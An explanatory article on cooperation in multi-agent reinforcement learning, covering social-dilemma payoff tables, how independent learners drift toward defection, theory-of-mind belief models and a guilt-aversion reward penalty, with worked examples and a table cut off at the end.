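# Belief Modelling and Guilt Signals as Mechanisms for Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

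## Social dilemmas and why independently trained agents fail to cooperate

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent receives a numerical reward for its actions and adjusts its behaviour to get more. When each agent learns only to increase its own reward, the group often ends up behaving in a way that gives every agent less than it could have had. One remedy is to give an agent a model of what others will do and what they expect, and to reduce its reward when it fails to meet those expectations, a penalty that works much like guilt in people.

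In game theory, a social dilemma is a situation in which the choices that are best or safest for each agent leave the group worse off than cooperation would. Farmers who share an irrigation channel face one every year, because they all gain from a clean channel but each would rather somebody else cleaned it.

### Two payoff tables

The smallest social dilemmas are matrix games, in which each agent picks one action and a table gives the payoffs. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, shown here as the donation game. Each agent can give up 1 unit of payoff to give the other agent 2. Doing so is cooperation, and refusing is defection. The row agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

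| Prisoner's Dilemma | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 1, 1 | −1, 2 |
| Defect | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

If the partner cooperates, an agent gets 2 by defecting and 1 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the agent gets 0 by defecting and −1 by cooperating. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases, because an agent that cooperates gives up 1. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no agent can gain by changing its own choice alone, and the only one in this table is mutual defection. An outcome is Pareto efficient when no other outcome would make one agent better off without making another worse off. Mutual defection is not Pareto efficient, since both agents would get 1 instead of 0 if they both cooperated.

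In the Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose whether to hunt stag, which takes both of them to catch, or hare, which either can catch alone. *Theory of Mind with Guilt Aversion Facilitates Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (Nguyen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2020) uses the numbers below to test a guilt-averse learner.

| Stag Hunt | Partner hunts stag | Partner traps hare |
|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 40, 40 | 0, 30 |
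| Trap hare | 30, 0 | 20, 20 |

An agent whose partner hunts stag receives 40 for hunting stag and 30 for trapping hare. If the partner traps hare, the agent receives 20 for doing the same and nothing for hunting stag. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium for both agents to hunt stag or for both to trap hare, but only the stag equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

An agent has no incentive to abandon the joint hunt if it expects its partner to hunt stag, but it may do so if it doubts that its partner will. If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, stag pays 40*p* on average and hare pays 30*p* + 20(1 − *p*), so stag is the better choice only when *p* exceeds 2/3. An agent that thinks its partner is equally likely to choose stag or hare should therefore trap hare. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's notion of risk dominance compares the two equilibria by multiplying the losses each agent would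 suffer by deviating alone. The product is 10 × 10 = 100 for the stag equilibrium and 20 × 20 = 400 for the hare equilibrium, so hare is risk-dominant.

*Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi et al., 2017) calls the two motives greed and fear. Let *R* be the payoff for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection, *T* for defecting against a cooperator and *S* for cooperating with a defector. A matrix game is a social dilemma when *R* > *P*, *R* > *S*, 2*R* > *T* + *S*, and at least one of *T* > *R* (greed) and *P* > *S* (fear) holds. The Stag Hunt meets only the fear condition. The Prisoner's Dilemma meets both, so it involves mistrust as well as temptation. Removing the mistrust would not produce cooperation, because an agent certain of its partner's cooperation still gains 1 by defecting.

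Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, offers a quick way to tell the two cases apart by holding the partner's choice fixed and finding which action earns the highest reward. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that action is the same whatever the partner does, while in the Stag Hunt it depends on the partner's choice.

The right remedy depends on which dilemma the agents face. In the Stag Hunt, a well-founded belief that the partner will hunt stag is enough to bring about cooperation. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, even a perfect forecast of the partner's move does not produce cooperation by itself, so a remedy has to change the payoffs or attach later consequences to defection. Success in the Stag Hunt is therefore weak evidence that a method will work in the Prisoner's Dilemma. This matters for the guilt-averse learner of Nguyen and colleagues, which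 they tested only in games with the structure of a Stag Hunt.

### How two learners drift apart from cooperation

An agent in reinforcement learning follows a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It aims to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards over time, with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by δ^*t*, where the discount factor δ lies between 0 and 1. At δ = 0.99, a common setting, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one. The value of a situation is the return the agent can expect from there if it keeps to its policy.

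Policy-gradient methods express the policy through adjustable parameters *w* and move them, again and again, in the direction that most increases the expected return *V*:

*w* ← *w* + α ∇*V*(*w*)

where α is the step size. Agents usually estimate this gradient from play. Actions that turned out better than expected become more probable, and actions that turned out worse become less so. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used method of this kind, limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. At the setting that Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, used, the algorithm gives no further credit for a change that takes an action's probability more than 20% away from its old value.

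In an example small enough to work by hand, each of two agents has a single parameter *w* and cooperates with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e^−*w*). Its partner cooperates with probability *q*. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's expected reward is 2*q* − *p*, because it gains 2 when its partner cooperates and loses 1 when it cooperates itself. The slope of this reward with respect to *p* is −1 for any *q*, so the update is *w* ← *w* − α*p*(1 − *p*), where α is the step size. In the Stag Hunt, the same steps give a slope of 30*q* − 20, which is positive only when *q* is above 2/3. The table shows the updates for pairs of identical learners, with a step size of 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and 0.1 in the Stag Hunt, where the payoffs are larger.

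| Updates | Prisoner's Dilemma: probability of cooperating | Stag Hunt: probability of hunting stag, starting at 0.50 | Stag Hunt: the same, starting at 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.83 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each update would raise an agent's reward if its partner's policy stayed fixed, but both agents update at once. In the first update, each agent gains 0.06 by cooperating less and loses 0.12 because its partner also cooperates less, so both end up with a lower reward. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium the agents reach depends on where they start. The set of starting points that lead to an equilibrium is called its basin of attraction, and the pair that starts at 0.50 is in the basin of the equilibrium where both hunt hare.

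Leibo and colleagues call such learners independent, meaning that each treats the others as part of its environment, which therefore keeps changing as they learn. Experimental results match the arithmetic. Ordinary policy gradient reached cooperation from only 27% of the starting points that Shcherbinin and colleagues tried in a Stag Hunt, and in 8 of 100 runs of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Nguyen and colleagues put PPO learners on a four-by-four grid with a moving stag and some hares, with payoffs a tenth of those above. Learners that started near the hares learned to trap them very early in training.

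Random exploration does not reliably move a pair out of the hare equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán calculated what happens when agents revise their choices one at a time and usually, but not always, pick the better reply. The payoffs differ from those in the table above, but in both cases matching a stag hunter gains half as much as matching a hare trapper (10 versus 20 in the table). With frequent errors, the pair spends 26% of its time hunting stag together and 43% trapping hare together. As errors become rare, the share of joint hare trapping rises above 99.99%. The learning rule is simpler than PPO, but the same reason applies to both. Trapping hare is the safer choice when a partner may make mistakes, and more data or a larger network does not change that.

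Independently trained agents can fail to learn cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, even though they can answer defection with defection in the next round. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained pairs of policy-gradient learners that remembered the previous round. To favour cooperation, each game began as if both agents had just cooperated and had only a 5% chance of ending after any round. The agents could have learned tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move. However, they learned to cooperate reliably only when the payoffs made cooperation the better choice even in a single round, which meant the game was no longer a social dilemma.

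Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found an exception by simulating 2,500 selfish learners in a repeated donation game with the same benefit-to-cost ratio of 2. Each policy consisted of two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated and the probability of cooperating after it defected. Let *r* be the first minus the second. In the units of the table above, a little more cooperation costs an agent 1 per unit and returns 2*r* through the partner's response, so it raises the agent's payoff only when the partner's *r* is above 1/2. When all agents learned at the same rate, the population ended in unconditional defection. When learning rates varied widely, it ended in nearly full cooperation. By the time the whole population had stopped cooperating after defection, slow learners were still cooperating after cooperation,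 which kept cooperation worthwhile. Selfish learners can therefore escape the dilemma, but these followed the exact gradient of their payoff against the entire population, an advantage that most trained agents lack.

Biologists study closely related dynamics using the replicator equation, in which a strategy's share of a population grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average. As Garrido-Merchán recounts, Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that a simple reward-driven learning rule follows this equation when its steps are very small. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) credits Bernasconi and colleagues with formally linking the equation to one common form of policy gradient. These links make evolutionary models of guilt relevant to learning agents.

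### Dilemmas that unfold over time

Real dilemmas usually involve more than one choice, and a Markov game can model them. The game has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all agents' actions, and a reward function for each agent. Agents may observe only part of the state. A matrix game is the special case with a single state. A social dilemma in a game with multiple states is called a sequential social dilemma, and an agent has to learn a pattern of behaviour to cooperate in one.

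Leibo and colleagues test whether a Markov game is a social dilemma by sorting policies into cooperative and defecting ones according to a measured behaviour, playing them against each other, and checking the long-run payoffs against the inequalities given earlier. In their game Gathering, two agents collect apples and can fire a beam that temporarily removes the other, and the policies were sorted by how often the agent fired. Agents trained where apples were scarce fired more often than agents trained where they were plentiful. With more than two agents, fear means that defecting yields a higher payoff than cooperating when few others cooperate, and greed means that it does so when many others cooperate.

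Three such games recur in the research on cooperation. In the Coin Game, which Lerer and Peysakhovich played on a five-by-five grid, two agents each have their own colour. An agent gets a reward of 1 for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. An agent that leaves its partner's coin alone gives up a reward of 1 to spare the partner a loss of 2, as in the donation game.

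The other two games come from *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018). In its experiments, both had five agents and a reward of 1 per apple. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent leaves the field to clear waste from a distant aquifer, and cleaning earns no reward. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when more of them remain nearby, and an area picked bare never recovers. Standard policy-gradient learners failed to reach good outcomes in either game.

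In *SocialJax*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) built their own versions of all three and trained independent PPO agents on them. In one condition each agent learned from its own reward, and in the other all agents learned from a common reward.

| Game | Mean return, individual reward | Mean return, common reward |
|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 39 | 164 |
| Cleanup | 0 | 970 |
| Harvest (open map) | 67 | 420 |

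Guo and colleagues also measured whether greed or fear drove defection. They found greed in Cleanup, where the rest do better by picking apples once enough agents clean. They found fear in Harvest and in the Coin Game, where an agent with a cooperative partner did better by cooperating. The Coin Game result conflicts with Lerer and Peysakhovich's tournament, in which a coin-grabbing agent earned 109 points against a cooperator, while a cooperator in its place would have earned 68. The two groups used different versions of the game and different trained agents to represent cooperation and defection. The same game can therefore produce different types of failure, so a designer should measure the type with the agents actually in use.

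Giving every agent the group's total reward could resolve the dilemma, as the common-reward column suggests, but it requires one designer to control all the agents. An agent trained this way in the Coin Game lost 56 points a game when Lerer and Peysakhovich matched it with a selfish one. Even within a team, a common reward makes it hard for an agent to tell which of its own actions helped, and it lets some agents idle while others work. In Cleanup, the return rose from 970 to 1,780 when Guo and colleagues had each agent weight other agents' rewards half as much as its own.

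Other remedies let agents keep their own interests. With direct reciprocity, an agent responds to how its partner has treated it, and with reputation, or indirect reciprocity, to how the partner has treated others. Reward shaping adds a term to the environment's reward, and the agent learns from the sum. Guilt aversion, a loss of utility from giving a partner less than it expected, is added to a learning agent this way. To know what a partner expected, the agent needs a theory of mind, the ability to represent what another agent wants, believes or intends. In the Stag Hunt, estimating what a partner will do can be enough for cooperation if the estimated chance that it hunts stag is above 2/3. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, such estimates can help only if something else lowers the payoff from defecting by more than the 1 that defecting gains.

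## Modelling what another agent will do and what it believes

An agent model is any learned prediction of another agent's actions, beliefs or responses. In the Stag Hunt, an agent can use one to judge whether its partner is likely enough to hunt stag to make hunting stag worthwhile. Calculating a guilt penalty also requires an estimate of what the partner expected. Agent models range from a running count to a large neural network, and in all of them a "belief" is only a stored estimate, usually a probability.

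### From counting actions to first-order beliefs

The simplest agent model is a count of the partner's past actions. If a partner has hunted stag in 7 of 10 rounds, the agent estimates a 0.7 chance that it will do so again. This estimate of what another agent will do is a zero-order belief. A plain count gives old rounds as much weight as recent ones, so it adapts slowly when the partner is also learning. If a partner trapped hare for ten rounds, it would have to hunt stag 21 times in a row to bring the estimated chance of stag above 2/3.

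De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2013), in *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?*, used exponential smoothing instead. After each round, the agent moves its belief a fraction λ, the learning speed, of the way towards what its partner just did. At λ = 0.2, if the partner hunts stag five times in a row, the agent's belief that it will do so again rises above 2/3, however low it was before.

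An agent with only zero-order beliefs treats its partner as a creature of habit. It cannot foresee that the partner will react to what the agent itself has been doing. For that it needs a first-order belief, an estimate of what the partner expects the agent to do. De Weerd's first-order agent stores three numbers. In the Stag Hunt, they are:

- *b*₀, the probability that the partner will hunt stag;
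- *b*₁, the probability that the partner assigns to the agent hunting stag, as far as the agent can tell;
- *c*, the agent's confidence, between 0 and 1, in predictions that it makes from *b*₁.

De Weerd and colleagues wrote the update for competitive games, but it applies directly to the Stag Hunt. With the payoffs used earlier, one round goes as follows.

1. The agent predicts its partner's choice by taking the partner's place. The partner faces the same 2/3 threshold, so the agent predicts stag if *b*₁ is above 2/3, and hare otherwise.
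2. It blends this prediction with its zero-order belief. The blended probability of stag is (1 − *c*)*b*₀ + *c* if it predicted stag and (1 − *c*)*b*₀ if it predicted hare.
3. It hunts stag if the blend is above 2/3.
4. Once both choices are known, it adjusts its confidence. A correct prediction changes *c* to (1 − λ)*c* + λ, and a wrong one changes it to (1 − λ)*c*.
5. It moves *b*₀ towards what the partner did and *b*₁ towards what it did itself, both by the fraction λ.

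The agent moves *b*₁ towards its own choice because it assumes that its partner watches and learns just as it does, and at the same speed.

Suppose *b*₀ is 0.7, *b*₁ is 0.6 and *c* is 0.5. An agent with only the zero-order belief would hunt stag, since 0.7 is above 2/3. The first-order agent predicts that its partner will trap hare, since the partner expects stag with probability 0.6, which is below 2/3. This prediction lowers the agent's blended probability of stag to 0.35, so it traps hare too. In this case, the more elaborate belief model makes the agent less cooperative.

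### The update as printed for the guilt-averse learner

Nguyen and colleagues built their guilt-averse learner on this update. Their agents hold beliefs about whether a partner's whole policy is cooperative, rather than about single actions, and at the end of each episode they learn which kind of policy each agent followed. The paper's equations also differ from De Weerd's in two important ways.

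In De Weerd's version, the agent discards the blend after using it to choose an action. The stored belief *b*₀ moves only towards what the partner did. In the version that Nguyen and colleagues print, the agent adjusts its confidence *c*, computes the blend and saves it as the new *b*₀. The partner's choice therefore affects *b*₀ only by raising or lowering *c*. Confidence also replaces λ as the step size for *b*₁.

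The table shows the effect with a partner that never cooperates. The agent hunts stag and its partner traps hare in every round. Both beliefs and the confidence start at 0.5, and λ is 0.2. Each entry is the probability the agent assigns to its partner hunting stag.

| After round | De Weerd and colleagues: stored belief | De Weerd and colleagues: blend for the next choice | Nguyen and colleagues, as printed: stored belief |
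|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.89 |

Under both rules, the agent's own stag hunting soon pushes *b*₁ above 2/3, after which the agent wrongly predicts that its partner will hunt stag. De Weerd's agent recovers because, although its blend jumps to 0.78, each mistake lowers its confidence and its stored belief keeps falling. Under the printed rule, every wrong prediction goes into the stored belief, so the agent grows more certain that its partner will hunt stag, even though the partner has failed to do so six times out of six.

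The printed rule can also prevent an agent from learning. De Weerd and colleagues start confidence at zero for an unfamiliar opponent. If an agent using the printed rule starts there with *b*₁ at 0.5, and its partner always hunts stag, the agent wrongly predicts hare. Its confidence therefore stays at zero, and neither belief ever changes.

The discrepancy may be in the printed equations and not in the code behind the experiments. It would be hard to spot in self-play, where agents train against copies of themselves, because two agents that both hunt stag soon expect each other to do so under either update rule. The discrepancy matters more against an exploitative partner. Nguyen and colleagues compute the guilt penalty from these same beliefs, so anyone rebuilding the agent would do better to use De Weerd's update.

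### Inferring goals from behaviour

Counting and smoothing both wait for finished choices. In a Markov game, an agent can often read its partner's aim from its movements while the hunt is still going on. Bayesian inference does this by comparing how likely those movements would be under each possible goal:

P(goal | movements) ∝ P(movements | goal) × P(goal)

Suppose a stag hunter steps towards the stag 80% of the time and a hare trapper does so 40% of the time, perhaps because the hares lie in a similar direction. If an observer initially considers both goals equally likely, seeing one step towards the stag raises the probability that the agent is hunting it to 2/3, and a second step raises it to 4/5. The observer can use the same calculation to infer what an agent believes. A partner that walks to an empty corner where the stag used to be probably thinks the stag is still there.

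To estimate P(movements | goal), the designer usually assumes that the partner plans sensibly for whatever goal it has, and runs a planner for each candidate goal. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) note in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* that this kind of inference needs few observations, but requires the designer to specify the possible goals in advance and involves heavy computation at decision time, which grows exponentially with the number of agents.

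In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) replaced the hand-built planner with ToMnet, a neural network that learned to predict agents by watching many of them. Its character net compresses an agent's past episodes into a short list of numbers, and its mental-state net does the same for the current episode so far. A prediction net combines both with the current state to output probabilities for the agent's next action and predict which object it will eventually collect. Training on a whole population gives ToMnet a reasonable first guess about a new agent, which it refines after observing a few of that agent's episodes.

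In one experiment the network learned from 120 trained agents in small mazes and then had to predict the behaviour of 120 new ones. Some agents were blind, some could see nearby squares but had no memory, and some had both sight and memory. The network distinguished these three kinds from behaviour alone. It also separated the agents without memory into those that followed walls to the left and those that followed them to the right, a difference its designers had not known about.

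The best-known test of ToMnet concerned false beliefs. An agent had to visit a subgoal before collecting its favourite object, and objects sometimes swapped places when it reached the subgoal. If the swap happened outside its field of view, the agent carried on towards the object's old location. ToMnet could see the whole maze, yet it predicted that the agent would go to the old location, even when its training had included no swaps. It was less accurate about how far the agent could see, and predicted that distant swaps would have some effect on the agent's behaviour when they had none.

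Those predictions concerned behaviour, and to get the network to predict beliefs, Rabinowitz and colleagues had to train it on belief reports read out from inside the agents, which a real partner seldom supplies. They also studied each agent alone in its maze, and left putting the network inside an agent that has to act among others to later work.

Later designs have gone in that direction, mostly for teams. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends ToMnet so that one model predicts the actions and characteristics of several teammates. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) narrows the output to a fixed list of intentions in Overcooked, a cooking game for teams. The network gives the probability that each intention, such as picking up an onion from the pile, is active.

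The computation needed to model other agents often becomes a problem as groups grow. When Nguyen and colleagues moved from two agents to four, each agent had to estimate what every other agent believed about every member of the group, or 12 estimates per agent. In a group of ten, each agent would need 90. *A Brain-inspired Theory of Collective Mind Model for Efficient Social Cooperation* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this growth by training one network to represent the whole group, so the number of networks stays fixed. The agents trained on experience predicted by the network as well as in the real environment, and outperformed standard methods on navigation tasks and the strategy game StarCraft. The tasks were all cooperative, so the agents had no conflict of interest to overcome.

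### Three ways to put a belief model to work

An accurate model of other agents is useful only if it changes what an agent does. In *Theory of Mind as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Oguntola, Campbell and colleagues (2023) made predicting other agents' beliefs part of the reward. Each agent estimated facts about its environment and guessed the other agents' estimates. Its reward was the environment's reward minus a weighted penalty for errors in those guesses. An agent could reduce the penalty by predicting better or by steering towards situations in which the others' beliefs were easier to predict. The method needs access to the other agents' beliefs during training but not afterwards.

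They tested it in a game of deception with two landmarks, one of which was the target. Two "good" agents could work out which landmark it was, and an adversary had to find it by watching them. The good agents earned more when one of them was close to the target and when the adversary was far from it. The table shows average rewards over five training runs.

| Who received the belief-prediction reward | Good agents' reward | Adversary's reward |
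|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2.21 | −15.17 |
| Good agents | 2.76 | −17.78 |
| Adversary | 1.64 | −14.01 |

All agents in these three conditions estimated facts about the environment, so the differences come from the added reward. The reward helped whichever side had it and hurt the other. The good agents sometimes swapped landmarks mid-game, which would have confused an observer, while an adversary with the reward headed for a landmark more decisively. The good agents' own gain is small compared with the variation Oguntola and colleagues report, but the effects on the adversary are clearer. They call the results preliminary, and the results come from one simple game.

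Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference*, used beliefs for planning instead. In active inference, an agent chooses actions that it expects to lead to preferred observations and to reduce its uncertainty. Their agent keeps its own beliefs about the world separate from its estimate of the other agent's beliefs, so it can represent a partner that lacks information or is mistaken. To plan, it estimates what the other agent is likely to do given that agent's beliefs, considers its own replies, and predicts what both would then observe. It repeats this up to three steps ahead.

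In one test, two agents had to swap corners on a three-by-three grid. Without theory of mind, both took the shortest route, met in the centre and got stuck. When one agent had theory of mind, it predicted the collision and went round. In the other test, both agents knew of one apple. Without theory of mind, both went for the apple and one got nothing. With theory of mind, one agent searched elsewhere and both ate.

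Neither agent had any built-in preference for cooperating, so the improvement came from foresight. But the agents had little reason to conflict, since a collision was bad for both. The planner also knew the other agent's goals from the start. Pitliya and colleagues show example runs but give no statistics over repeated trials.

Jha and colleagues observed that much everyday behaviour follows a routine. For example, a driver can predict what a pedestrian will do at a crossing without knowing where the pedestrian is going. Their method, ROTE, uses a large language model to write many short Python programs that could have produced the behaviour seen so far. It then uses Bayesian inference to raise a program's weight when the agent does what the program predicts and lower it when the agent does something else, with a small allowance for error. The weighted programs together predict the agent's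 next action.

ROTE was tested in a grid world where agents moved coloured blocks, and in a household simulator where a robot assistant did chores. Its predictions were up to 50% more accurate than those of the alternatives, which included imitation learning and a language model that reasoned about goals and beliefs. It also predicted human players in the grid world about as accurately as other people did. The grid world's artificial agents were ten hand-written programs, which suits a method that models behaviour as programs, but the human players and the household robot did not follow such programs.

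Modelling the partner as a program is attractive in social dilemmas because one line of code can express tit-for-tat, whereas a count of past actions would record only that the partner cooperates some of the time. However, a program that predicts behaviour may not contain any estimate of what the partner expects, so a guilt penalty would need that estimate from another source.

### Whether a better model brings cooperation

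Belief modelling can bring cooperation when agents have compatible goals but fail for lack of foresight, as on Pitliya's grid. It can also help when interests only partly overlap. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2014) reports simulated negotiation games in which first-order agents made better trade offers. Agents that also reasoned about their partners' first-order beliefs did better still, though deeper reasoning brought diminishing returns.

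In the Stag Hunt, cooperation requires only a well-founded belief that the partner will cooperate too. The result therefore depends on what the agents believe at the outset, since an agent that accurately models a wary partner has good reason to trap hare. Nguyen and colleagues matched agents at random within a group for 5,000 rounds of a milder Stag Hunt, in which stag is the better choice once the partner's chance of hunting it exceeds 1/2. In the larger groups, agents that had theory of mind but no guilt moved towards cooperation much more slowly than agents with both, and ended with lower rewards.

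Evolutionary models instead examine when theory of mind would spread. Tom Lenaerts, Marco Saponara and colleagues summarise one such model in the workshop proceedings *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Its agents play the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or postpones, which doubles the pot. An agent that expects its partner to take next does better to take now. Perfect reasoners who work backwards from the end therefore take at the first step, but people in experiments usually wait longer.

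Each agent has a step at which it initially intends to take, and a number of levels of reasoning, *k*. An agent with *k* = 0 carries out its intention. An agent with *k* = 1 assumes that its partner has the same intention and does no reasoning, and works out the best reply. An agent with *k* = 2 assumes a partner with *k* = 1, and so on. In a six-step game, an agent that initially intends to take at the last step tends to take at about step 5 with one level of reasoning and step 4 with two. Agents occasionally make errors in this reasoning. Strategies spread because agents tend, imperfectly, to copy more successful ones.

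Agents with theory of mind came to dominate over a wide range of settings. In the settings that best matched human experiments, two levels of reasoning were the most common and more than three were rare. The population also became optimistic, in that agents started from the belief that the game would last longer than it usually did. Their reasoning then led them to take earlier.

Agents cooperate in this game by postponing, which lets the pot grow. They postpone because of their optimism and the errors that stop them from reasoning all the way back to the first step, rather than because of theory of mind. Each level of reasoning tends to shorten the game, because agents use it to take just before their partner does. The agents also hold fixed beliefs and never learn from a partner's behaviour, so Lenaerts and colleagues leave open what would happen to the optimism if agents could learn.

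In 2013, De Weerd and colleagues tested whether higher-order theory of mind could have evolved because it gives an advantage over others. Their agents played four zero-sum games, three of them versions of rock-paper-scissors and the other a bidding game. First-order and second-order agents clearly beat opponents with less theory of mind, while a third order added little. In one worked example, an agent relying on zero-order beliefs would play paper, but the same agent with a first-order belief predicts that its opponent will play paper, so it plays scissors.

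In the Prisoner's Dilemma, modelling a partner has both this competitive use and a cooperative one. Suppose an agent has a perfect model of its partner in the earlier donation game, repeated indefinitely with a discount factor of 0.99. If the partner plays tit-for-tat, the agent earns 100 by always cooperating and only 2 by always defecting, so the model gives it a reason to cooperate. If the partner always cooperates, the agent earns 100 by cooperating and 200 by defecting, so an equally accurate model gives it a reason to exploit the partner. An agent whose guilt makes it cooperate with everyone can be exploited in the same way.

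## Turning beliefs about others into a guilt penalty

An agent that can predict its partner still needs a reason not to exploit that partner, and a guilt penalty can provide one. Economists developed the idea for people before anyone applied it to learning agents, and comparing the two versions shows what the learning version keeps and leaves out.

### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

In ordinary game theory, a player's payoff depends only on what the players do. A hunter who traps hare while its partner hunts stag gets 30, whether or not the partner expected help. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, credit John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti with pointing out in 1989 that such a theory is badly suited to players who care about emotions or other people's opinions. Their alternative, psychological game theory, lets a player's utility at the end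 of a game depend on beliefs as well as actions. This framework is very general and gives little guidance on how to model any particular motivation, as Battigalli, Corrao and Dufwenberg (2019) note in *Incorporating Belief-Dependent Motivation in Games*, so guilt needs its own formula.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Guilt in Games*, supplied one, which they call simple guilt. For two players it works as follows.

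1. Before play starts, the partner has an expected payoff, based on its own plan and its beliefs about the other player.
2. If the partner receives less than that, the difference is its let-down. If it receives more, the let-down is zero.
3. Some of the let-down may have been unavoidable. The formula subtracts the smallest let-down that the player could have caused by any choice of its own, given what the partner did.
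4. The player's utility is its own payoff minus θ times what remains.

The guilt sensitivity θ is the most payoff a player would give up to avoid letting its partner down by one unit. A player with θ = 0.5 would give up at most half a unit.

Battigalli and Dufwenberg also define guilt from blame, in which a player cares how much others will think it meant to let them down. In one example, Ann and Bob can each steal from Cleo, who has $2 and expects to keep it. A lone thief gets $2, two thieves get $1 each, and Cleo loses everything either way. Under simple guilt, neither steals if θ is above 1, because a lone thief gains 2 and lets Cleo down by 2. Under guilt from blame, it matters that Cleo cannot tell who robbed her. At least one of the two would bear no more than half the blame, and that player steals unless θ is at least 2. The two kinds of guilt give the same pure equilibria (those in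 which nobody randomises) in two-player games with simultaneous moves and no chance events, so the distinction does not matter in the two-player Stag Hunt. It could matter in larger groups, where it is harder to tell who did what.

### How the learning agent computes guilt

Nguyen and colleagues gave a learning agent a version of simple guilt and named it ToMAGA, for Theory of Mind Agent with Guilt Aversion. It uses the two beliefs described earlier: *b*₀, the probability that the partner hunts stag, and *b*₁, the probability that the partner assigns to the agent hunting stag. From these it estimates φ, the payoff that the partner expects. With the Stag Hunt payoffs of 40, 30, 20 and 0, the estimate is:

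φ = 40*b*₀*b*₁ + 0*b*₀(1 − *b*₁) + 30(1 − *b*₀)*b*₁ + 20(1 − *b*₀)(1 − *b*₁)

Each term is one of the partner's four possible payoffs multiplied by the probability of the choices that lead to it. If both beliefs are one half, all four cases are equally likely and φ is 22.5. The agent then computes its penalty and adds it to its reward:

penalty = −θ · max(0, φ − what the partner received)

shaped reward = reward from the environment + penalty

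Suppose θ is 1 and the agent traps hare while its partner hunts stag. The partner expected 22.5 and received nothing, so the agent's reward falls from 30 to 7.5. If both had hunted stag, the partner would have received 40, more than it expected, so the agent would have kept its full 40.

Training repeats the same loop many times:

1. The agent plays an episode using its current policy.
2. It finds out whether each agent's policy in that episode was cooperative.
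3. It updates its beliefs and its confidence in them.
4. It computes φ, the penalty and the shaped reward.
5. It learns from the episode using the shaped reward.

In grid games, PPO performs the last step. In matrix games, the agent stores one value for each action and moves the value of the action it just took towards the shaped reward plus a discounted estimate of its best payoff in the next round. That estimate is the same whichever action the agent took, so the difference between the actions' values comes from the shaped reward.

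The loop requires the agent to know its partner's payoffs and to receive a correct label for each policy. Most social reward terms also require knowledge of others' payoffs, but *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose, 2026) avoids this by having each agent learn a model of its own reward and apply it to what it sees others do.

ToMAGA also departs from the economists' formula in three ways, one of which is timing. Battigalli and Dufwenberg use what the partner expected before play, but ToMAGA computes φ after updating its beliefs. Suppose both beliefs start at one half, the agent traps hare and its partner hunts stag. With De Weerd's update and a learning speed of 0.2, *b*₀ rises to 0.6 and *b*₁ falls to 0.4, which lowers φ from 22.5 to 19.2. By trapping hare, the agent has reduced its own estimate of what its partner expected. Computing φ from the beliefs held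 before the episode would avoid this.

ToMAGA also averages over the partner's possible choices, although the partner knows its own plan. With *b*₁ at one half, a partner that plans to hunt stag expects 20 and one that plans to trap hare expects 25, but ToMAGA estimates 22.5 for both. The agent knows by the end of the episode which choice its partner made, so it could use the figure for that choice.

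Finally, ToMAGA penalises an agent even for let-down it could not have prevented. If φ is 40 and the partner unexpectedly traps hare, an agent that hunted stag incurs a penalty of 10θ, even though trapping hare would have left the partner with 10 less. In the matrix game, this does not change which action is better against a given choice by the partner, because the unavoidable part of the penalty is the same for both actions. However, it can lower the reward of an agent that did everything it could to avoid letting its partner down.

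### When stag becomes the only equilibrium

A large enough penalty changes the equilibria of the game. The table shows the agent's shaped reward when φ is fixed at 22.5.

| Agent and partner | Reward from the environment | Partner's let-down | Shaped reward, θ = 5 | Shaped reward, θ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, stag | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
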